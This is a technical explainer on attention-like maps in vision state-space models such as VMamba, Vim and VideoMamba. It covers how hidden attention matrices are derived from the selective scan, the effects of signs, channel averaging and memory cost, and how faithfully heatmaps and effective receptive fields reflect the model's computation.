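# Attention-like maps in vision state-space models such as VMamba: what they show and what they do not

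## How VMamba passes information between image patches

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) presented VMamba as a general-purpose vision backbone, a neural network that turns an image into numerical features that a classifier, object detector or segmentation system can use. It is a state-space model, which processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary in a hidden state of fixed size. The more familiar vision transformers use attention, which produces an explicit table of weights between all parts of the image. Researchers often draw these tables as pictures of where a network "looks". VMamba has no attention layer and computes no such table, but something similar can be reconstructed from its internal coefficients, and several groups have done this for VMamba and related models. The meaning of the resulting pictures depends on how the network moves information from one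 part of the image to another.

### Patches and attention

A vision transformer first cuts the image into small squares called patches. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, also called a token. Each vector typically has a few hundred entries, called channels. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 patches.

At this point each vector describes only its own square, so the network has to combine them. In softmax self-attention, learned matrices turn the vector of each patch i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The network compares the query of patch i with the key of every patch j and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one:

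a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, y_i is the new vector of patch i, and the weight a_ij is patch j's share in y_i. The table holds 38,416 weights for 196 patches, and would hold almost ten million for the finer 56×56 grid that VMamba starts with. Liu and colleagues designed VMamba to avoid this quadratic growth.

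### The selective scan

The replacement for attention comes from Mamba, a sequence model that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tested on language, DNA and audio. Its core is the selective scan. The scan takes the patches in a fixed order, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treats each channel separately. For each channel it keeps a hidden state h of N numbers, which starts at zero, and at every patch it performs two operations:

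h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The state update shrinks the old state by the factor Ā_t and adds the current input x_t, scaled by B̄_t. The readout y_t is a weighted sum of the entries of the state. (VMamba also adds a multiple of x_t directly to y_t, so a patch always has a short path to its own output.)

These coefficients depend on four quantities, A, B_t, C_t and the step size Δ_t. A is a set of learned numbers, normally negative, that stays the same for every image. The network computes the other three from the current patch, which is why the scan is called "selective". In earlier state-space models, all four were constants. The network then computes Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) and, in VMamba's simplified form, B̄_t = Δ_t B_t. A large Δ_t drives Ā_t towards zero, which erases the earlier state, and gives the current patch a large weight in the new state. A small Δ_t leaves the state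 almost unchanged, so the patch contributes little. B_t gives finer control over what enters the state, and C_t over what is read from it.

Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number per state, A = −1 and B = 1, the update reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the current patch. Suppose three patches have g values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Working through the updates gives h_3 = 0.8 x_3 + 0.02 x_2 + 0.09 x_1. Patch 1 counts for more than patch 2 although it lies further back, because patch 2 hardly entered the state. Expanding the full recurrence in the same way yields a weight for every pair of positions, the hidden attention matrix from which researchers draw attention-like maps.

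The example resembles the final VMamba models, which use N = 1, whereas the original VMamba used N = 16. With N = 1, each channel of each scan retains only a single number about the preceding patches. B and C still vary with the input.

### Routes, blocks and stages in VMamba

In a scan, each position can use information only from earlier positions. That suits text, but an image has no natural beginning, so VMamba scans the grid of patches in four ways: row by row from the upper left corner, column by column from the same corner, and both of these in reverse from the lower right. Each scan has its own coefficients. A merge step then returns the outputs to their grid positions and combines the four results at each one. The row-wise scan and its reverse are enough to connect every pair of patches, but the column-wise scans shorten the path between vertical neighbors. On a 56×56 grid, the patch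 directly below another is 56 steps away along the rows and one step away along the columns. These distances affect what the maps look like.

VMamba also passes information between patches through a 3×3 depth-wise convolution, applied before the scan, which recomputes each position from its immediate neighbours within the same channel. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing it on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 82.60% to 82.25% in VMamba-T, the smallest model, and from 82.26% to 80.88% in a variant with only one scan route. The convolution thus makes up for much of what the missing routes would have supplied, but a map of scan weights does not show its contribution.

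Around these parts run residual connections, which add a result to the vector that was there before instead of replacing it. In the final design each block has two:

u = x + Scan(x)

z = u + FFN(u)

"Scan" stands for the convolution, the four routes and the merge, and "FFN" for a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both formulas omit normalisation. The old vector x passes through the block unchanged as one term of the sum. A large scan weight therefore does not always mean a large change in the vector, because x may be larger than what the scan adds.

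VMamba arranges its blocks in four stages. For a 224×224-pixel image, the first stage works on a grid of 56×56 positions, one for every 4×4 pixels. Downsampling layers between the stages merge neighbouring positions, so the grid shrinks to 28×28, 14×14 and then 7×7. The final version of VMamba-T has 2, 2, 8 and 2 blocks in these stages. A position in the last stage corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels, but its vector contains information from all over the image.

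To classify the image, VMamba averages the 49 vectors of the last stage, applies one linear layer to obtain 1,000 class scores and converts these to probabilities with a softmax. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, a study of what VMamba-T's last blocks encode, describe the same readout. Because averaging and the linear layer are both linear, the score of class c is simply an average over positions:

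s_c = b_c + (1/49) Σ_i w_c·z_i

where z_i is the vector that the last stage delivers at position i, w_c is the learned weight vector of the class and b_c a constant. No position has a privileged role. A map that starts from a single chosen patch covers one forty-ninth of what the classifier uses, even in the last stage.

### Blocks with a gate and blocks without

"VMamba" refers to two blocks, because Liu and colleagues changed the design as they revised their paper. The original, or vanilla, block has two branches and no feed-forward network. One branch contains the convolution and the scan. The other computes a gate from each position's own vector, and the block multiplies the scan's output by this gate channel by channel.

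An earlier revision of the paper describes the redesign in steps from V0 to V9, with the gate removed between V6 and V8. Liu and colleagues justify the removal by arguing that the selectivity of the scan already does the gating. A later revision labels the steps with letters, drops the gate at step (e), and uses the name Vanilla-VMamba for the version with the gate and VMamba for the version without it. It also compares two otherwise identical networks and shows that the gate made almost no difference to classification accuracy, which was 82.24% with the gate and 82.17% without it.

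Other papers do not always distinguish the versions by name, but the number of parameters usually shows which one they mean. The tiny model has about 23 million parameters with the gate and 30 or 31 million without it. *VideoMamba* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a VMamba-T with 22 million parameters and 82.2% accuracy in a comparison, so this must be the gated version.

A gate acts on each position separately and moves no information between positions. Gu and Dao demonstrated this with a task in which a network has to copy certain tokens from a sequence and ignore randomly spaced filler. A non-selective scan reached 18.3% accuracy. Placing that scan in Mamba's gated block raised accuracy to 56.4%, whereas a selective scan without a gate reached 97.0%. The gate can still cancel the scan's output in a channel when its value there is close to zero. A map of a gated block that omits the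 gate therefore shows what the scan collected, which may differ from what the block passed on.

### Vim and VideoMamba

Much of the testing of such maps used two relatives of VMamba. One is Vision Mamba, or Vim (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), whose layout is closer to that of a plain transformer. It cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and keeps the resulting 14×14 grid through all 24 blocks. Each block scans the sequence of patches forwards and backwards, multiplies both outputs by the same gate and adds them. Unlike VMamba, Vim also gives each patch a position embedding, a learned vector that marks its place.

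The larger difference is in how the models classify the image. Vim adds a class token to the sequence and uses only that token's final vector, whereas VMamba averages all patches. Among the arrangements Zhu and colleagues tried with the tiny model, averaging gave 73.9% accuracy, a class token at the start gave 75.2%, and one in the middle, which became the default, gave 76.1%. The middle token receives information from the upper seven rows of patches through the forward scan and from the lower seven through the backward scan.

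VideoMamba extends Vim's two-way block to video. It cuts each frame into patches and joins the frames into one sequence, so patches at the same position in successive frames are 196 steps apart at a resolution of 224 pixels. Li and colleagues moved the class token to the start of the sequence. The forward scan starts there, so within a block the token can receive information from the patches only through the backward scan, which ends at the token. *READ* (2026), a method for attributing VideoMamba's predictions to regions and frames, builds on this property.

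| Model | Scan routes | Gate | Grid at 224 pixels | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-VMamba | four | yes | 56×56, shrinking to 7×7 | average of 49 positions |
| VMamba | four | no | 56×56, shrinking to 7×7 | average of 49 positions |
| Vim | two | yes | 14×14 throughout | class token in the middle |
| VideoMamba | two | yes | 14×14 per frame | class token at the start |

Results from one of these models do not necessarily hold for another. For instance, a method that traces information into a class token cannot be applied directly to VMamba, which has no class token, and would need a different starting point.

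### Three questions for a map

A block map is a picture of the scan's coefficients for one block, which give how strongly the output at one position depends on the input at another. It involves no class and does not show what later blocks do with the result.

Another question is which parts of the image affect the output. A patch can have a large weight in one block and still not affect the class scores, because a later block discards its contribution or the residual path outweighs it. Answering this question requires tracing information through the whole network, or changing the image and observing the scores. A masking test takes the second approach by covering regions in order of their heatmap ranking.

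A patch can affect the output without explaining why the model chose one class over another. For example, a patch of grass that raises the scores for "horse" and "zebra" by the same amount does not favour either class. Even a map made for one class shows only where the relevant evidence lies, not whether the network responded to the stripes, the outline or the colour.

Yu and Park plotted the magnitude of each position's vector in the last block of VMamba-T beside a Grad-CAM heatmap, which uses gradients to mark the regions that contribute to a class score. The largest vectors often lay in the background, while Grad-CAM marked the object, so the magnitudes were not a reliable map of the evidence for the class. The background pattern persisted when Yu and Park removed the scan and retrained the network, so it cannot be clearly attributed to the scan either.

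Two terms from research on language models help in judging a map. Faithfulness, as defined in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the same paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can persuade people whether or not the model's prediction was correct. A heatmap that neatly covers the dog in a photograph is plausible simply because a person would look there too.

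Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can observe the reasoning process directly and compare the map with it. Researchers rely on proxies such as the masking test, each of which makes its own assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

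## Rewriting the selective scan as an attention matrix

The weights of a block map follow from the scan's coefficients by substitution alone. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) carried out this substitution for Mamba layers in general and tried the resulting matrices on language models and Vim. A revised version (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Both versions work with scans in one or two directions, but VMamba's four routes need an extra step.

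### Unrolling the recurrence

Consider one channel of one scan. The hidden state starts at zero, and substituting each state update into the next gives

h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

Every input enters the state once, scaled by the B̄ of its own position, and each later position multiplies what is left of it by another Ā. The output y_i reads the state through C_i. Collecting everything that stands in front of x_j gives

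y_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_ij x_j

α_ij = C_i (Ā_(j+1) · … · Ā_i) B̄_j

These α_ij are the entries of the hidden attention matrix. When j = i, there are no decay factors and the weight is C_i B̄_i. When j > i, the scan has not yet reached patch j, so the weight is zero, as is the whole upper triangle of the matrix. If the state holds N numbers, they evolve without mixing, and α_ij is the sum of N such products. Each weight is a single product in the final VMamba, where N = 1, and a sum of sixteen in the original version.

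The decay takes a simpler form once Ā_k = exp(Δ_k A) goes in, because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. For each entry of the state,

α_ij = C_i · exp(A (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i)) · Δ_j B_j

A is negative, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as step sizes accumulate. The decay of an earlier input therefore depends on the total step size since that input, rather than the number of patches. With A = −1, forty patches with Δ = 0.01 each leave 67% of an earlier input in the state, while a single patch with Δ = 2 leaves 14%.

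Decay also does not guarantee that recent positions dominate. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found that the weights in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model, concentrate more on the first token in deeper layers.

The ACL version of the formula is the one to implement. In the 2024 version, Ali and colleagues first write the product correctly, but in the next line they put A outside the exponential, giving exp(ΣΔ)·A. For A = −1 and a total step size of 1.1, the correct factor is exp(−1.1) = 0.33. With A outside, the factor is −3.0, which has the wrong sign, and its magnitude grows with distance. The ACL version moves A back inside the exponential. The general expression with the product of Ā's is correct in both versions.

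### Queries, keys and history

Ali and colleagues interpret the formula as a variant of attention with three factors. C_i acts as a query and depends only on the patch that receives information. Δ_j B_j acts as a key and depends only on the patch that supplies it. The exponential between them represents the history and has no counterpart in softmax attention. Before normalisation, an attention weight depends only on patches i and j, while a scan weight also depends on every patch that the route visits between them.

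Ali and colleagues' published version of this reading is approximate. The network computes Δ with a softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which is positive for every z. To simplify the interpretation, they replace it with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a patch with negative z has no key and leaves the history unchanged. The two functions differ most at z = 0, where softplus gives 0.69 and ReLU gives 0. The split into query, history and key holds exactly with the original Δ, without this replacement.

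*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) describes the same correspondence for Mamba-2, a later variant of Mamba. It notes that attention limits its weights by dividing them by a normaliser, whereas Mamba does so by gradually reducing the influence of older context.

Liu and colleagues derive an equivalent expression for VMamba but group the factors differently. Their key is B_j alone, and they include the step size in the value, so their matrix weights Δ_j x_j instead of x_j. The output is identical, but each column of the matrix lacks the factor Δ_j. A patch that the scan hardly writes into the state, with Δ_j = 0.01, therefore gets a weight a hundred times larger than in Ali and colleagues' matrix. Both factorisations are exact, so choosing which one makes the better picture requires another criterion.

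### How the matrix differs from softmax attention

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one. In the scan, the step size and the exponential are positive, but the product of C_i and B_j can have either sign, so the weight can too. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to applying transformer theory to Mamba, because proofs about how attention moves tokens rely on positive coefficients, which Mamba does not guarantee. A patch with a negative weight can still be important, and it can even raise the output if the input it multiplies is also negative.

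The rows also need not sum to one. One patch's weights may add up to 3 and its neighbour's to 0.02, but the two maps look equally intense if a plotting program stretches each to the full colour range. For their figures, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and applied min-max rescaling. They caution that some columns that look active after rescaling have little activity in practice.

The missing normalisation also affects accuracy. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) starts from a vision model with linear attention, which has queries and keys but no exponential, and applies Mamba's distinctive features one at a time. Dropping the normalisation lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.6% to 72.4%. Adding Mamba's decay, which the paper calls the forget gate, raised it to 78.4%. The paper attributes this gain to the decay favouring nearby patches and providing information about position.

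A third difference is that all channels in an attention head share one matrix, whereas each channel in the scan has its own. Ali and colleagues compare Vim-Tiny, which has 384 channels per block, to DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer with three heads. Vim-Tiny has 128 times as many matrices, or 2,048 times as many if one counts the separate products for a state of N = 16. These matrices are not independent, because all channels share the B and C computed at each position and differ only in A and Δ.

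For VMamba in particular, the small state restricts what a single matrix can express. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper on Mamba-2, proves that a state-space model with state size N is the same operation as multiplication by an N-semiseparable matrix, in which every rectangular block on or below the diagonal has rank at most N. With N = 1 the weight splits into a factor for the receiving patch and a factor for the supplying patch:

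α_ij = [C_i exp(A S_i)] · [exp(−A S_j) Δ_j B_j]

where S_i is the sum of all step sizes up to position i. The ratio between the weights of two earlier patches is therefore the same for every patch that comes after both. In softmax attention, a patch on the dog's ear and a patch of sky can rank the rest of the image in entirely different orders. Within one channel and one route of VMamba they cannot, except that one of them may have more patches behind it. Any further difference between their maps has to come from combining channels and routes.

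### How much the matrix depends on the image

Older state-space models such as S4 have constant coefficients, so the matrix is the same for every image. Ali and colleagues prove that these earlier layers mix positions in a fixed pattern, while the selective scan, like attention, mixes them in a pattern that depends on the input. Their theorem does not establish how strongly the pattern depends on the input in a trained model.

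Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied MambaVision, which combines Mamba scans with self-attention. They replaced Δ, B and C with averages over 256 reference images. One variant used a separate average for each position, which removes the dependence on the image but preserves any fixed spatial profile. Another used one average for all positions, which turns the scan into an ordinary convolution whose weights depend only on distance along the scan route.

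Freezing the coefficients in a single MambaVision block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. When all Mamba blocks were frozen together, dependence on the image accounted for 20 to 32% of the blocks' contribution, across three model sizes. Most of that dependence came from B and C, while Δ behaved largely as a fixed profile over positions. If VMamba behaves similarly, much of a block's map would look alike for any photograph. Kousar and Zia did not test VMamba, whose blocks have no attention layers to handle part of the computation.

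### Adding VMamba's four routes

Each route produces a matrix in its own order, where row 2 may mean the second patch of the top row or the second patch of the left column. To combine them, one has to translate all four into a common numbering. Let π_r(i) be the place of patch i on route r, and α^(r) the matrix of that route. The merge adds the four outputs at each position, so the combined weight in one channel is

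M_ij = Σ_r α^(r)_(π_r(i), π_r(j)), for r = 1, 2, 3, 4

Row i of M, reshaped to the patch grid, is the block map of patch i. It contains the weights of all other patches in the output at patch i. Column j, reshaped the same way, contains the weights of patch j in the outputs at other patches.

For two different patches i and j, exactly two of the four terms can be non-zero, one row-wise and one column-wise. Suppose i is in row 5, column 5, and j is in row 3, column 8. The row-by-row route visits j before i, so it contributes a weight and its reverse does not. The column-by-column route visits i first, so only its reverse contributes.

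Diagonal entries are an exception because a patch is available to itself on every route. M_ii therefore has four terms, none reduced by decay, while the entries for other patches have only two each. As a result, maps that include the diagonal tend to have a bright spot at the chosen patch. The spot reflects the computation, since the block adds all four terms to the output, but it is a poor reference for judging the other patches. Leaving it out allows a fairer comparison among them.

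The diagonal of α is also incomplete, because Liu and colleagues simplify their derivation by leaving out VMamba's direct term from input to output. For Vim, Ali and colleagues add the matrices of the two scan directions, so each diagonal entry has two terms and every other entry has one.

*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) also combines VMamba's four routes into one matrix per block and image, with 56² × 56² entries in the first stage. It doesn't give a formula for how it handles channels or signs, so the numerical meaning of a dark or bright square in its maps is unclear.

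### Signs and channel averages

There is still a separate M for each channel, and VMamba-T has between 96 and 768 channels depending on the stage. Inspecting up to 768 maps for each patch is impractical, so most published pictures average them. Weights of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, the same result as for two channels where the patch has zero weight.

How often this happens depends on the version of the model. With N = 16, as in the original VMamba, each weight is a sum of sixteen products that decay at different rates, so it can be positive in one channel and negative in another. With N = 1, all channels of a route agree on the sign for a given pair, because the sign comes from C_i and B_j, which the channels share. But each route has its own coefficients, so different routes can have different signs for the same pair. For example, if the row-wise and column-wise terms are +0.5 and −0.2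 in one channel, and +0.2 and −0.5 in another, the sums are +0.3 and −0.3, and their average is zero.

The block adds the routes within each channel, so if a patch contributes +0.3 through one route and −0.3 through another, it has no direct effect on that channel's output. Cancellation between channels should be treated differently, because a linear layer after the scan combines the channels with learned weights, many of them negative, rather than equal ones. Two channels that cancel in an equal-weight average may therefore reinforce each other in that layer's output.

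Taking absolute values before averaging keeps the channels from cancelling each other, but it also hides whether a patch adds to the output or subtracts from it. Taking them after averaging does not recover the weights that have already cancelled. If they are taken before the routes are summed, the map counts weights that the block itself cancels.

Ali and colleagues compared several of these choices on Vim by scoring how much heatmaps built from the matrices overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Averaging the channels gave an overlap of 51.5%, taking the maximum gave 48.7% and taking the minimum gave 34.7%. A second method multiplies the averaged weights by gradients for a class. With this method, setting negative products to zero gave 54.2%, keeping them gave 48.7% and taking absolute values gave 48.2%. The treatment of signs can evidently change a heatmap a good deal. However,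 overlap with object outlines measures plausibility, and a choice that scores well may still misrepresent what the block computes.

Averaging across channels also hides differences in their range. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) plotted VMamba's weights separately for each channel in their paper on *MixerCSeg*, a model for finding cracks in road surfaces. In some channels the weights covered the whole image, and in others only the area around the chosen patch. Averaging a broad map and a narrow one gives a bright centre with a faint halo, which may not match any single channel.

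Zhao and colleagues built a model around this division. It sends the channels with the largest Δ through a self-attention module as "global" channels and the rest through a local module. The formula for α does not obviously support treating channels with large Δ as global. For equal A, a larger Δ makes a channel's state decay faster, which shortens its range. A also differs between channels, so a channel's range depends on the product of Δ and A.

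### Parts of the block outside the matrix

Each column j of M corresponds to a blend of patch j and its eight neighbours, rather than to patch j alone, because VMamba applies a 3×3 convolution before the scan. A large weight at the edge of an object may therefore be due to something one patch further out.

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to take in such components. For a Mamba block they write

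H = W α Z M_conv

M_conv is the convolution written as a matrix. The next step is the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), so a diagonal matrix Z containing these sigmoid values reproduces it exactly. W represents the gate in the same way. Wolf and colleagues leave out the remaining linear layers, which mix channels but not positions.

H was developed for Mamba, which uses a one-dimensional convolution. Adapting it to the final VMamba would mean removing W, because that model has no gate, replacing α with the sum over the four scan routes, and making M_conv represent the 3×3 convolution on the grid. Even then, the matrix would cover the computation only up to the scan's output, leaving out the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

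### The cost of storing the matrices

A complete set of maps for a block requires the quadratic-size matrices that VMamba avoids. In the first stage of VMamba-T, each of the 96 channels needs a matrix of 3,136² entries for each of the four routes. The sizes below are for one image, at four bytes per number.

| Stage | Positions | Entries per channel and route | Channels | Entries per block, all routes | Memory per block |
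|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 9,834,496 | 96 | 3.8 billion | 15.1 GB |
| 2 | 784 | 614,656 | 192 | 472 million | 1.9 GB |
| 3 | 196 | 38,416 | 384 | 59 million | 0.24 GB |
| 4 | 49 | 2,401 | 768 | 7.4 million | 0.03 GB |

The matrices for all fourteen blocks take up about 36 GB for a single photograph, including 30 GB for the two first-stage blocks. Omitting the empty triangle of each matrix would halve this. Adding each channel's matrix to a running average instead of storing it reduces a first-stage block to one 39 MB matrix, which is a practical reason why averages are so common.

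Ali and colleagues name the matrix's quadratic size as a limitation of their method and describe how to avoid much of it. The map of one patch requires only one row of the matrix. Working backwards from that patch and reusing the product of decay factors at each step gives the row in time proportional to the number of positions. In the first stage of VMamba-T, one row for all channels and routes holds 1.2 million numbers, less than 5 MB.

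*READ* also avoids the quadratic table and scales linearly with sequence length. On the medium-sized VideoMamba, accumulating its map block by block took 172 milliseconds and 0.06 GB of memory, compared with 3.5 GB when it keeps the intermediate values of all blocks.

### A patch that erases others

Suppose one channel has A = −1 and B = C = 1 throughout, and three patches have step sizes Δ = (1, 0.1, 1) and inputs x = (2, 0, 1). The first patch enters the state with weight 1. The second multiplies the state by exp(−0.1) and the third by exp(−1), so patch 1 contributes 2·exp(−1.1) ≈ 0.67 to the third output. Patch 3 contributes 1. Patch 2 contributes nothing because its input is zero, even though its weight is nonzero.

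If the step size of patch 2 rises from 0.1 to 2 and everything else stays the same, patch 1 contributes only 2·exp(−3) ≈ 0.10.

| | Δ_2 = 0.1 | Δ_2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of patch 1 in output 3 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Contribution of patch 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Weight of patch 2 in output 3 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Contribution of patch 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of patch 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 1.67 | 1.10 |

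Patch 2 has removed most of patch 1 from the output. A map of contributions, meaning weight times input, is blank at patch 2 in both cases because that patch's input is zero. A map of weights does change there, from 0.04 to 0.74, but for a separate reason, which is that a larger Δ also gives more weight to the patch's own input. If B_2 were zero as well, the weight of patch 2 would be zero in both cases, and patch 2 would have removed most of patch 1 without appearing in either kind of map. The only trace would be that patch 1 is darker than it might have been, which can't be seen from a single map.

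A patch can have a large step size Δ even when its input in the example is zero. The example follows one channel, but the network computes Δ, B and C from all channels of the patch. A patch of uniform background could be zero in that channel and still have a vector that produces a large Δ.

Ali and colleagues use a task of this kind to compare the scan with attention. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the length of the current run of ones. A zero adds nothing to any count but resets the count for later positions. They prove, in a simplified setting with one-dimensional inputs, that one channel of a selective scan can solve the task at any length, while a single attention head cannot solve it for more than two elements. The ability to erase the effect of earlier inputs is therefore part of the scan's advantage over attention, and it is the part that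 a table of pairwise weights represents worst.

### Fixed coefficients and total effect

For a given image, multiplying the matrix by the scan's inputs gives the scan's exact output, apart from the direct term and rounding error. This works because, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) states in its comparison of heatmaps with human gaze, the recurrence is linear when Ā, B̄ and C are treated as fixed, though their values change with the image.

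When patch j changes, its Δ_j, B_j and C_j change with it. The weights in column j change because the patch now writes to the state differently, and the weights in row j because it reads differently. Through the decay factor, so does every weight that connects a patch before j with a patch after it. The weights between two patches on the same side of j stay as they were. For a small change in a single channel, the effect on output i is

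∂y_i/∂x_j = α_ij + Σ_k (∂α_ik/∂x_j) x_k

The hidden attention matrix is the first term of the derivative. The second term is the input's effect on the output through the coefficients, and it can be larger than the first or have the opposite sign. Any network has a first-order approximation of the form y = αx around a given input, but Wolf and colleagues reserve the name "attention" for layers where α depends on the input. The selective scan meets this definition because its coefficients depend on the input, which is also why its attention weights differ from its derivatives.

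Softmax attention has the same problem, because changing one patch changes a row's normaliser and therefore every weight in that row. In VMamba, the change also spreads through the convolution, which alters the scan's input at up to nine positions, and through all later blocks, which recompute their coefficients from their inputs.

Suppose that patch 2 in the example has a step size of 2, and that covering it with a grey square reduces the step size to 0.1 while its input in the channel stays at zero. Patch 2 contributed zero, so the matrix computed from the original image implies that the third output will stay at 1.10, but it rises to 1.67. The matrix correctly breaks down the output for the image that the network processed, but it does not predict what the output would be if a patch changed.

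## The activation maps and receptive fields in the VMamba paper

Liu and colleagues published two kinds of picture of how VMamba processes an image. Their activation maps show the scan's weights for one chosen patch. Their effective receptive fields show gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Other researchers have drawn feature maps, which show a property of the vector at each position. Each kind of picture comes from a different computation, though readers can easily take any of them as a map of what the network attends to.

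### Activation maps for a query patch

To draw an activation map, Liu and colleagues choose one patch, the query, and take its row from a table of weights. They compute this table for each scan route in two versions:

without decay: Q Kᵀ

with decay: (Q ⊙ w)(K / w)ᵀ

Row i of Q is C_i, row j of K is B_j, and w_i is the product of all decay factors from the start of the route up to patch i. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. A mask zeroes the weights of patches the scan has not yet reached. In the second version, the decay factors up to patch j cancel in the ratio w_i / w_j, which leaves the exponential from the hidden attention matrix. The factor Δ_j is absent because Liu and colleagues count it as part of the value.

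An implementation of the formula should avoid computing w directly. With A = −1 and an average step size of 0.1, w would shrink to about 10⁻¹³⁶ over the 3,136 patches of the first stage. This rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point, so dividing by it fails. Subtracting the sums of step sizes before taking the exponential gives the same ratio and avoids dividing by zero.

The query's row from a single route covers only part of the image. For example, the row-by-row route reaches the query before the patches below it. Liu and colleagues therefore reshape the query's row from each of the four routes to the image grid and combine the four maps. In describing this procedure, they do not say how they treat negative weights or how they reduce the channels to one picture. The channels need reducing only in the version with decay, because all channels of a route share B and C.

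### Accumulated history along the route

Liu and colleagues conclude that the scan captures and retains information from the patches it has passed. They describe each row of the table as relating the current patch to all previously scanned foreground patches "impartially".

The version without decay cannot show whether the scan has retained a patch, because its weight for a pair of patches, C_i·B_j, does not depend on anything that happened between them. A patch at the start of the route would keep the same weight even if the scan had since erased it completely. The version with decay does reflect what happened between the patches. The table compares both versions with the hidden attention weights from the earlier three-patch example, where A = −1, B = C = 1 and the step sizes are (1, Δ_2, 1).

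| Weights in output 3 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without decay, any Δ_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With decay, Δ_2 = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1 |
| With decay, Δ_2 = 2 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Hidden attention, Δ_2 = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Hidden attention, Δ_2 = 2 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1 |

When patch 2 erases most of patch 1 from the state, the only maps that change are those that include decay. Even these maps give patch 2 the same weight, 0.37, whether or not it erases patch 1, although it writes to the state twenty times as strongly when it does.

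In the final VMamba, Q Kᵀ also shares a limitation with the hidden attention matrix. On any one route, the patches that come before both of two queries are ranked in the same order for each query, or in reverse order if the sign changes. The map for a patch on the dog may therefore highlight the dog simply because the dog's patches have large B values. Comparing it with the map for a background patch would help show whether the choice of query mattered.

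Liu and colleagues also map the diagonal entries of each table back onto the image grid, and report that the result separates foreground from background. Since w_i / w_i = 1, both versions of the table have the same diagonal, C_i·B_i. Each diagonal value measures how strongly a patch's output depends on its own input. These values may well differ between an object and its surroundings, but each involves only one patch, so they contain no information about mixing between patches.

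### Effective receptive fields

The receptive field of an output unit is the part of the image that can affect it, but much of that area may have almost no effect in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible impact on a central output unit. They measured impact with the derivative ∂y_0/∂x_p, where y_0 is the central output and x_p is pixel p. To compute it, one runs an image through the network, sets the gradient to 1 at the centre of the output and 0 elsewhere, and propagates it back to the pixels. The derivative usually depends on the image, so most of their results are averages over many inputs.

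In convolutional networks, the effective receptive field can be much smaller than the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues show that with n layers of k×k kernels and equal weights, an input pixel's impact on an output unit falls off with distance from the field's center roughly like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty 3×3 layers have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only about 3.7 pixels.

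*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), which Liu and colleagues cite for the method, describes how to turn these derivatives into a picture. The method sums the central outputs over all channels, takes the derivative of that sum with respect to every pixel, and sets negative values to zero. It then adds up the values over the images and the three colour channels to give each pixel a score, takes log₁₀(score + 1), and divides by the maximum to bring the picture to a common range.

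These steps affect how large a field appears. Scores of 999, 99 and 9 become 3, 2 and 1, so a pixel with less than 1% of the strongest pixel's score still appears at a third of full intensity. If all scores are far below 1, the scale is almost linear and a pixel with the same relative score nearly disappears. The apparent size of a field therefore depends partly on the size of the gradients and the number of images. A pixel can also drop out if it raises some channels and lowers others, because the channels are summed first.

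Liu and colleagues plotted effective receptive fields for 1024×1024-pixel inputs and compared VMamba-T with two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T), a transformer that restricts attention to local windows (Swin-T), and a plain vision transformer (DeiT-S). After training, only DeiT-S and VMamba-T had fields that covered the whole image. DeiT-S responded fairly evenly to all pixels, whereas VMamba-T responded most along a cross through the centre, which reflects its scan routes.

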